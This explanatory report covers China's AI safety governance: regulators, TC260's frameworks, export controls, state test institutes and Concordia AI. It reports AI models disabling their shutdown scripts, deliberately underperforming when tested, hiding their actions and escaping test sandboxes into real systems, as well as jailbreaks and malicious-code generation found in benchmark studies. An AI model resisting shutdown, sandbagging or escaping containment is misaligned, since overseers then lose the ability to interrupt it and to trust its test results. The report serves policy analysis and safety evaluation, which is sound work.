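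The filing also has little effect on released weights. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Uploading weights to an American website is not in itself such a service. Most leading developers also run a chatbot in China and must file for it, but the CAC assesses the hosted chatbot with its keyword filters on, and the downloadable version lacks those filters. If a second Chinese company downloads the model and opens its own public chatbot, that company must make sure the service complies.

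### How a warning becomes a requirement

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). New concerns tend to enter through the voluntary layers. First, scientists or legal scholars persuade officials that a risk deserves attention. TC260 then describes the risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance for the whole industry rather than a company's safety framework. Next, a standards committee works out how to test for the risk and what counts as a pass. Finally, a regulator requires companies to meet the standard to do business.

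The content tests have gone through every step. Severe risks have reached the second step and, in places, the third. In early 2025, Concordia AI noticed that plans for technical standards included frontier risks, and TC260 has since set up an AI safety working group.

Work on AI agents is furthest along. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report covering 11 threats from agents and proposing eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that most of the report covers everyday problems such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. But the report also proposes limits on how independently an agent may act and ways for people to intervene. In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering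 from improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

The CAC seems to prefer this gradual approach. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. An update is easier to revise than a regulation, and companies get notice of what might become compulsory. But this approach can be slow. The content tests took about 20 months to go from a technical document to a national standard in force, and a leading developer may release several generations of models in that time.

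### Loss of control in the three frameworks

TC260 published the first version of its AI safety governance framework on 9 September 2024 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative (DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024)). TC260 included an explicit loss-of-control scenario, writing that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, traces how this passage developed.

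In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before doing these things. It also made "preventing loss of control" part of a general principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", which depend on where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of what technical experts and policy advisers in China worry about.

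Version 2.0 was weaker on remedies. TC260 warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but its only countermeasure was to better assess how security flaws spread from open-source ones. Sheehan and Singer call that countermeasure unsatisfying, but consider it a significant development that TC260 acknowledged the risk.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance with two bodies close to the regulator, other research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The earlier versions treated loss of control as a future possibility. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down and carried on with their tasks. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately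 did worse, or hid what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt models and to trust safety tests. It adds in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, which could outrun people's ability to foresee or control it.

TC260's example of models breaking into real systems closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. TC260 doesn't name the company. If it meant this incident, news of a foreign safety failure reached an official Chinese document in about two months. This is fairly good evidence that foreign findings, at least those about actual events, reach the people who write Chinese standards.

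TC260 also discusses open weights more frankly in version 3.0. It writes that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot then fix every copy. It criticizes closed models too, because they are hard for outsiders to audit.

None of the three versions is binding. In a CCTV interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 3.0 is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. He added that companies that follow it will win more trust from customers. Its use in supervision could matter a good deal to a company that has to deal with the same officials every time it launches a service. However, regulators can only measure a company against fairly specific advice, and much of the framework's language on catastrophic risk is still general. For example, TC260 promises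 to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

China's leaders now use similar language. In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI (OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026)). In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. In September, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had also flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. A warning from the CAC matters more in practice than one from TC260, because the CAC runs the filing system and could add biological questions to the test bank. Until it does, a company can pass the filing without testing for biological risks.

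Official opinion also varies. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon (AI Safety in China).

### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics committees

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state is to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. AI Safety in China concluded that the amendment gave developers no new binding duties and did not directly address dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The amendment is mainly useful as a legal basis for later rules.

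The ethics review measures require more of companies. The industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other institutions issued the final version on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they begin. The draft required this only "where conditions permit", but the final version omits that phrase. An organisation can pay an outside service centre to carry out the review. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and the same centre may not carry out both reviews.

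China's general rules on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, require an ethics committee to have at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant science, in ethics and in law. The committee must include both men and women, as well as people from outside the organisation. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed.

These committees could address severe risks that the filing misses. They review research before it starts, so in principle one could object to a model that its company plans to release only as weights, never as a Chinese chatbot. But the company chooses the committee, and a few outside members may struggle to stop a project that the chief executive wants. The 2023 rules also list research that needs the second review. The AI entries cover systems that can sway public opinion, highly autonomous decision systems in settings that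 affect safety or health, and human–machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions. A language model that gives good advice on growing viruses doesn't clearly fit any of these entries.

CAICT and another state institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, plan to write supporting standards on how to assess ethical risks and what skills reviewers need. Companies will have a strong reason to run biological and cyber tests if the standards call for committees to request the results, but most committees will probably check only for bias and privacy problems if the standards mention nothing else.

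### The 2026 export controls and open weights

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

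The ministries' reasons for the export controls include severe risks. They want to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson said that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might use such tools against critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The ministries would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Models with at least two trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, would need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, as Chan Ho-Him (2026) notes in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*.

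China's best models could still be released under these controls. Technology that is already public falls outside them, and future open-source releases would get automatic licences (Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026)). The ministry describes this as more or less "report and export". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that access through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets customers' software use a model on the developer's servers) is also exempt.

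Suppose that Northlake, the invented start-up, builds a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. It could sell German customers access over the internet without a licence or, with an automatic licence, publish the weights for anyone to download. But to install the same model in a German carmaker's own data centre, it would have to apply for a licence in the ordinary way. The carmaker could presumably avoid the delay by downloading the public weights. The arrangement makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, and more sense as a way to keep valuable know-how in China without damaging the open-source strategy.

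The commerce ministry's plans for updating the list also support this conclusion. In published answers to journalists, the ministry promised to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced, even though a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears.

One part of the policy already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for foreign use. On the form, they mainly state who is exporting and receiving the technology, and its destination, purpose and value. Safety test results are not among the main items. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and went ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax then told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had also registered models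 it had not yet released (Yicai, 2026).

Registration gives officials a record of an open-weight model before its release, which the filing system does not. They could later require a safety report with each entry, and several Chinese scholars have proposed stronger checks. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier scheme from Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would file basic open-source technology with the regulator, put frontier technology through a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the technology most important to national security closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to ban the release of any weights that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons.

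Huang's proposal comes closest to the "do not release" duty in the Seoul commitments, but the October draft does not adopt it. A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a reason to think the proposal unnecessary. He argued that few people have the computing power to run China's largest models at a scale that would threaten the country, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for threats to the Chinese state but less convincing for biological weapons, because a few hours of good advice to the wrong person might be enough, and anyone can rent the hardware for that.

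### Where outsiders can take part

Standards committees are the most open part of the system. TC260 has admitted Concordia AI to its new AI safety working group, where members discuss test methods. Few AI safety advocates in any country have that kind of access. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European readers, reported that TC260 was also inviting experts to help write a standard on grading AI applications. A foreign researcher with a well-designed biological test would probably do better offering it to a Chinese member of such a group than writing to the CAC.

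Public consultations are open to more people, but companies have the most to gain from them and the most relevant knowledge. The CAC and four other agencies changed their rules on AI companions between the draft and the final text, which they completed in April 2026. The draft would have required a person to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final rules ask for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies also narrowed the rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. The commerce ministry consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies before it published anything on exports, so a comment sent in November would have reached officials who had already heard from the companies.

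Chinese experts can raise foreign ideas in settings closed to foreigners. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that AI might escape control by repeatedly improving itself (Concordia AI). It isn't known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. The Carnegie Endowment credits an internationally connected group of Chinese experts with building a national body that could join foreign discussions of frontier risks and still fit China's politics. Foreigners sometimes speak to officials directly. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for warning about AI's dangers, spoke privately with Chinese officials during the 2025 World AI Conference.

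Three groups of legal scholars have written model AI laws, and some of their colleagues have called for provisions on extreme risks. The shortest proposal, from Nanjing University, would ban some uses of AI and attach extra duties to systems whose capabilities could cause systemic risk. But scholars' access to officials does not guarantee influence. Geopolitechs found in 2025 that much of the academic debate seemed to have little effect on policy. In April 2026, state media published two articles against a single AI law, on the grounds that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. A senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation, so it may still pass an AI law, though perhaps not one of the scholars' drafts.

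Outsiders cannot take part in the filing process. The CAC does not publish companies' security assessment reports or the reasons for its decisions, and foreign evaluators have no right to comment. They were also not present when the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in 2026 to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Foreign ideas are most likely to affect such a meeting if a Chinese adviser or company has already taken them up.

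### Whether regulators are the strongest route

Regulators have the most power over developers. The state controls access to the Chinese market and provides resources that these companies need. An article in Lawfare argues that tighter American export controls make Chinese companies more dependent on the state, which gives them more reason to follow Beijing's priorities.

Censorship is the best evidence of how much regulators can change what developers do. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused to answer, evaded the question or repeated the official position on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Rival companies are very unlikely to have all chosen these responses independently. Officials demanded censorship, TC260 set tests for it, the CAC required models to pass them before launch,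 and companies changed their models.

Chinese regulators have so far put political control ahead of preventing catastrophe, and critics use the same facts to argue that catastrophe doesn't concern them. But a regulator that can demand a 95% refusal rate for questions on separatism could demand the same for questions on nerve agents without a new law. The technical side would be harder than it is for insults to the Party, which any official can recognize, because it takes specialists to judge whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen would work. Refusals that a company adds to satisfy the CAC would also do little to make open-weight models safer, since users can remove them.

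The objection about growth is stronger. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority". Officials softened the training data rule in 2023 and the companion rules in 2026, and they gave open-source exports automatic licences. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models attract goodwill and customers abroad. Cheung and Wang add that these models help Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware and let the government and the military run AI offline on secret data. A regulator who wanted to hold back a leading open model would have to argue against all of these state interests.

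Officials do sometimes put safety first. When they relaxed the companion rules for adults, they tightened them for minors, banning virtual partners and requiring parental consent for children under 14. Officials imposed this cost on companies because the harm was easy to understand and politically sensitive. If they came to see AI-assisted bioterrorism in the same way, perhaps after an accident or a clear order from Xi, the CAC could require safeguards against it in every public chatbot in China within months, which no voluntary pledge could achieve.

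Regulation currently offers more leverage than any other route, but it has had little visible effect on severe risks. Companies may already be running biological or cyber tests because they expect the CAC to ask for them, or because an official has asked in private. Because the filing is secret, this is almost impossible to check from outside. Foreign observers can count accepted services and read three versions of the framework, but they cannot find out whether the CAC has ever rejected a model because it was dangerous.

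## State-backed safety institutes and their tests

A regulator can require tests for biological or cyber risks only if somebody has designed tests that work. Britain and the United States announced new government bodies for this, called AI safety institutes, in November 2023. China has left the work to existing state-backed organisations. The most important are Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both builds and tests models, and CAICT, the think tank that drafted the AI Industry Alliance's pledge. Beijing also has its own smaller safety institute. CnAISDA, the association launched in February 2025, represents many of China's leading institutions internationally.

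### Why China has a network

Several groups wanted to become China's safety institute. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traced the rivalry through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome a national institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. New institutions then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the one China eventually chose.

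Forming a network let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others and put off deciding who, if anyone, should test Chinese models on its behalf. Canada, France and India had similarly spread the job across existing institutions.

The government also had a diplomatic reason to settle the matter. Other countries' institutes had set up an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents CnAISDA as an attempt to join it.

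### CnAISDA's members, backing and resources

CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a news item from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, names eight founding institutions. Six are universities or research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, belong to the industry ministry (MIIT). The China Center has done little on AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or advocate for industrial growth.

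The association's founders were already well connected. Fu Ying, who announced it in Paris, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work. They and their colleagues had attended international meetings on AI risk for years, which made them the obvious people to represent China once other governments had safety institutes. They also asked for little, since a network for talking to foreigners would not slow down any Chinese company.

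Fu said in February 2025 that CnAISDA had government support. Five months later, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, became the first official to confirm this publicly, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI. It is still unclear which department, if any, the association answers to.

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. It used Tsinghua's address and phone number. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. There was also no sign that CnAISDA had a mandate to test models or demand information from developers.

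Its main visible activity has been holding events. In July 2025 it organised the World AI Conference's first flagship session on safety and issued the revised industry pledge there. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the session that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A year later CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao described Tsinghua's progress in automating tests of advanced models, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for grading the maturity of safety capabilities.

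### The case that it is mainly for diplomacy

Much about CnAISDA's design gives sceptics grounds for doubt. It launched abroad, and its website was only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but reverses the order in Chinese. When the party called for a supervision system in 2024, many observers expected an institute that would test Chinese models, but CnAISDA is a platform for meetings. Even Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who are sympathetic to the founders, think the government backed it mostly to take part in global discussions.

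In reply, they argue that the association matters because it strengthens people who are sincerely worried about catastrophe. They suggest it may already have influenced China's leaders, and point to the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented" risks and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This is fairly weak evidence, because the scientist who briefed the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, comes from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a founding member of the association, and the leaders could have heard such ideas from many advisers.

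Several CnAISDA members do test models for dangerous abilities, but the association can't take much credit for that. CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, ten months before the association existed, and the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory was proposing warning lines for AI that July. The association may still encourage this work, because Chinese scientists who meet foreign testers regularly will want results of their own to show them. On the evidence so far, the sceptics are right about CnAISDA itself, and anyone hoping to influence a Chinese developer should pay more attention to the association's members.

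### The institutes in Shanghai and Beijing

Shanghai AI Laboratory has close ties to the people who write China's AI rules. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the lab, wrote the commentary on the CAC's website explaining the second version of TC260's framework. The lab also has local support. In 2025, it ran one of the World AI Conference's three flagship sessions with a Shanghai district government.

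The lab meets companies through the same committees. The drafters of one TC260 standard on generative AI safety include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, which appears to be the lab under its registered name. The lab also trains models, including SafeWork-R1, which it designed to reason about safety. Its staff therefore know the practical problems developers face, which should help them write tests that companies can run.

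The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works at city level. Its director, Zeng Yi, also sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, and he has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The institute appears to test Chinese models. In early 2026 it published a tool for finding security flaws in the agent program OpenClaw. Companies that run such agents could use the tool immediately, but it is unclear whether any leading developer shows the institute its models before release.

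### A framework with yellow and red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they meant as a guide for developers. It builds on Zhou's "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability. (On a graph with one on each axis, progress would follow a 45-degree line.)

The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, which here means harm that arises when AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt. For each danger, it has two lines. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model crosses it when a concrete path towards such an outcome becomes plausible. The lines create three zones:

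- **Green:** the developer can release the model in the usual way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model and how.
- **Red:** the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Testers place a model in a zone by considering what it can do, who or what might cause the harm, and where the model will run. Suppose that Northlake, the invented start-up, has a model that can spot the mistake in a failed procedure for growing a virus. If only a few hospitals can use it, through Northlake's own servers and with every request logged, a realistic attack is hard to construct. If Northlake publishes the weights, an extremist with little training could use the same ability without filters. The model might then belong in the yellow zone, even though its test score has not changed.

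The framework's red zone includes a duty to stop, which CAICT left out of the industry pledge. One of China's leading state-backed labs had therefore publicly endorsed that duty by July 2025. However, the framework is voluntary, and a developer of open-weight models would struggle to meet even the yellow zone's conditions.

### The July 2025 study

The two organisations applied the framework straight away. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, of which six came from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek and ten from Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers tested seven kinds of risk and found no model in the red zone.

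| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out an attack without human help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Dangerous knowledge; correcting failed laboratory procedures; refusing harmful requests | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
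| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in a test | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

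The biological result is the least satisfactory, because the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. They wrote that they would need a more detailed study of possible attacks to reach a firmer conclusion. They also found that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

Most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, so under the framework their developers should have been controlling how people used them. But 13 of the 18 had open weights, so anyone could already download them. Models from almost every company crossed the yellow line for persuasion, so it seems more likely that the line was too low to guide a release decision than that the developers had been reckless.

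The study is good evidence that foreign testing methods reach Chinese institutes. Elmgren and colleagues note that the lab ran some of its tests on Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese and Western testers were converging. Domestic pressure alone would not have led the lab to use Inspect.

In a February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai, but this time none came from DeepSeek. On the project's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, AI45Lab calls this version 1.5 and describes it as an incremental update.

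The researchers made several tests harder. They added 17 complex scenarios to their cyberattack test and checked how a model would act if it faced shutdown and had a chance to copy itself. In hacking puzzles, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own errors. Much more capable models came out later in 2026, so this result is no longer reassuring. The researchers also found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas if 1–5% of its training examples were bad.

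Version 1.5 is more useful to developers than the first study because it tests remedies. One training method reduced others' influence on models' opinions by up to 62% without making the models less capable, but instructions reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. The team updated only five of the seven risk areas and did not update biological and chemical weapons, where the first study had left the most doubt.

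### CAICT's tests

CAICT tests Chinese models more regularly than any other body in the state system. ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that only CAICT updated its benchmark frequently. Ding partly credits CAICT's partnership with the AI Industry Alliance, which brings in companies.

The first version, in April 2024, included questions on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. CAICT published less on these subjects in 2025 and concentrated on hallucination (making things up) and models that write code. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that all 15 models in one hallucination test made things up more than 10% of the time.

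The coding tests dealt with a more serious danger, that models would help people write malicious code. In July 2025, CAICT assessed 15 open models, of which nine came from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the safest grade. AI Safety in China reports the details, which CAICT published in full that November. When people without expertise asked for attack code, 32.7% of attempts produced code that worked, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards. They resisted just over half of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

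CAICT named the three companies but not the models behind most of the results, so readers can't tell which company made the two high-risk models, and a bank couldn't use the ratings to choose between Qwen and GLM. CAICT does occasionally name a model, as in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 fell into sensitive categories. More often it leaves the model unnamed, as when it reported that the harmful output of "a domestic reasoning large model" tripled when testers tried to provoke it.

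Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part. It also removes the main penalty for doing badly, since customers and journalists cannot compare firms. The companies presumably learn their own scores and may fix the problems quietly. CAICT does not need their permission to test open models, because it can download the weights. It could therefore publish a ranking, but doing so would annoy the companies that its industry alliance depends on.

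In February 2026, CAICT greatly widened the benchmark. Version 2.0 has a new section on frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds sections on agents and on industries such as energy and finance. Only three months earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

CAICT has so far added these subjects to its plans faster than it has published results on them. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many would carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. The June and July round was open to coding models, development platforms, smartphones and agents. Concordia AI observed that the categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test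 for the rest.

A company that does well in the 2026 round gets a certificate it can show to customers. A company that does badly presumably gets no certificate, which would hurt it only if its customers had come to expect one. Companies can also choose which products to enter, so a developer that suspects its coding model is unsafe could have its smartphone assistant certified instead.

### The industry ministry's new benchmark

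On 13 July 2026, another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate benchmark. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs. Applications were due the next day, according to Chen, so the centre had probably secured many of the participants beforehand.

The benchmark is to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will test a model with many unusual inputs, and people will supervise the results. The centre plans to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard that companies must meet before launching a public chatbot. This is probably deliberate, as the centre wants the platform to help companies comply with the rules. If the lists themselves match, the benchmark will make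 political and consumer protection tests easier to run but will add little on weapons or loss of control. Chen does not mention any plan to name companies or penalise those with poor scores.

Companies taking part will help write a test they later have to take. They know best how models fail, but they have an interest in leaving out questions they expect to get wrong. Many industries face this problem, and the usual remedy is to include independent experts who can object. How well that works here depends largely on whom the centre chose.

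### What hold the institutes have

None of these institutes can stop a release. Their influence over developers comes from their place in the system that sets future requirements for companies. Besides Zhou, the leaders of TC260's AI safety group include Wei Kai of CAICT and officials from bodies responsible for cybersecurity and policing. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at the group's May 2026 meeting, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests might later appear in a standard, even if a company ignores them now.

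CAICT is even closer to government. One of its safety reports has four authors, who came from CAICT itself, the AI Industry Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. A former MIIT vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* lists him among the guests at the alliance's February 2026 meeting, along with a serving MIIT official and CAICT's president. A developer's staff can hear informally at such meetings what MIIT is worried about.

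Personal ties are another route of influence. Yao founded an elite computer science class at Tsinghua whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. A former student may take his warnings more seriously than a foreign newspaper's. However, there is no way to measure how often this has changed a decision about a model.

The developers themselves did not seem very impressed as of mid-2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes conversations at that July's World AI Conference, where Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutes but was still largely absent from the labs' plans. Several people also complained that American chip restrictions left companies with less computing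 power for testing. That may be true, but it is also a convenient excuse, because a set of safety tests takes far less computing power than training a large model.

If companies respond mainly to rules, the institutes will have the most influence when they turn their research into requirements. The Carnegie Endowment cautions that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere, and a regulator would be unwise to make a launch depend on an unreliable test. TC260's 2026 priorities include agents and guardrails, for which the institutes already have practical tests. The priorities do not include biological weapons, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on that subject are still too uncertain to support a pass mark.

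## Concordia AI and other independent evaluators in China

CAICT, the state think tank, tests many Chinese models but usually does not say which ones did badly. Independent evaluators have no official standing, but they can publish a named model's weaknesses. They carry out third-party evaluations, meaning that they, rather than the developer, design and run the safety tests. Concordia AI is the best known. In November 2026 it published a DeepSeek-funded assessment of a DeepSeek model, which included some embarrassing results.

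### What Concordia AI does

Concordia AI has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to *Brian Tse*, a profile of its founder by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website. Concordia AI does research, runs events, advises clients, contributes to policy and monitors the risks of new models.

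Concordia AI's advisory work is the part of its work that outsiders see least. According to the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, he has advised some of the world's leading AI firms. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Concordia AI held a forum on frontier and agent safety with Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan, one of the founders of CnAISDA. For foreign readers, it writes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and a longer report on the state of AI safety in the country. A new edition of the report came out that month.

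Tse also holds several positions in official and semi-official Chinese bodies. GovAI lists him as an expert member of the AI Industry Alliance's safety committee, a governance adviser to the World AI Conference and an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Together with Concordia's place in TC260's safety working group, these positions let Concordia's staff raise concerns with both standards writers and developers' engineers, while few foreign evaluators could do either.

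Concordia advises companies and tests their models, but it is also one of the main sources of English-language news about them. A foreign reader who learns from its newsletter that a Chinese developer has become more careful therefore needs to know whether that developer is a client.

### Funding and the law on foreign nonprofits

Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, which generally means an organisation that has a social aim and earns at least some of its income by selling services. China has no national legal form of that name, so Concordia could be registered as either a company or a nonprofit. DeepSeek paid it a fee, so some of its money comes from the developers it studies. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from grants, or from which countries.

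The source of any grants matters because of China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017. To work legally in mainland China, a foundation, think tank or other nonprofit from outside the mainland must either register an office with the police, after finding an approved Chinese body to supervise it, or work through a Chinese partner that files for a temporary activity. Chinese organisations may not accept money from an overseas nonprofit that has done neither. The law also forbids overseas nonprofits to carry out or fund political activities, but it doesn't define the term. A foreign-funded campaign to make DeepSeek withdraw a model might well count as political.

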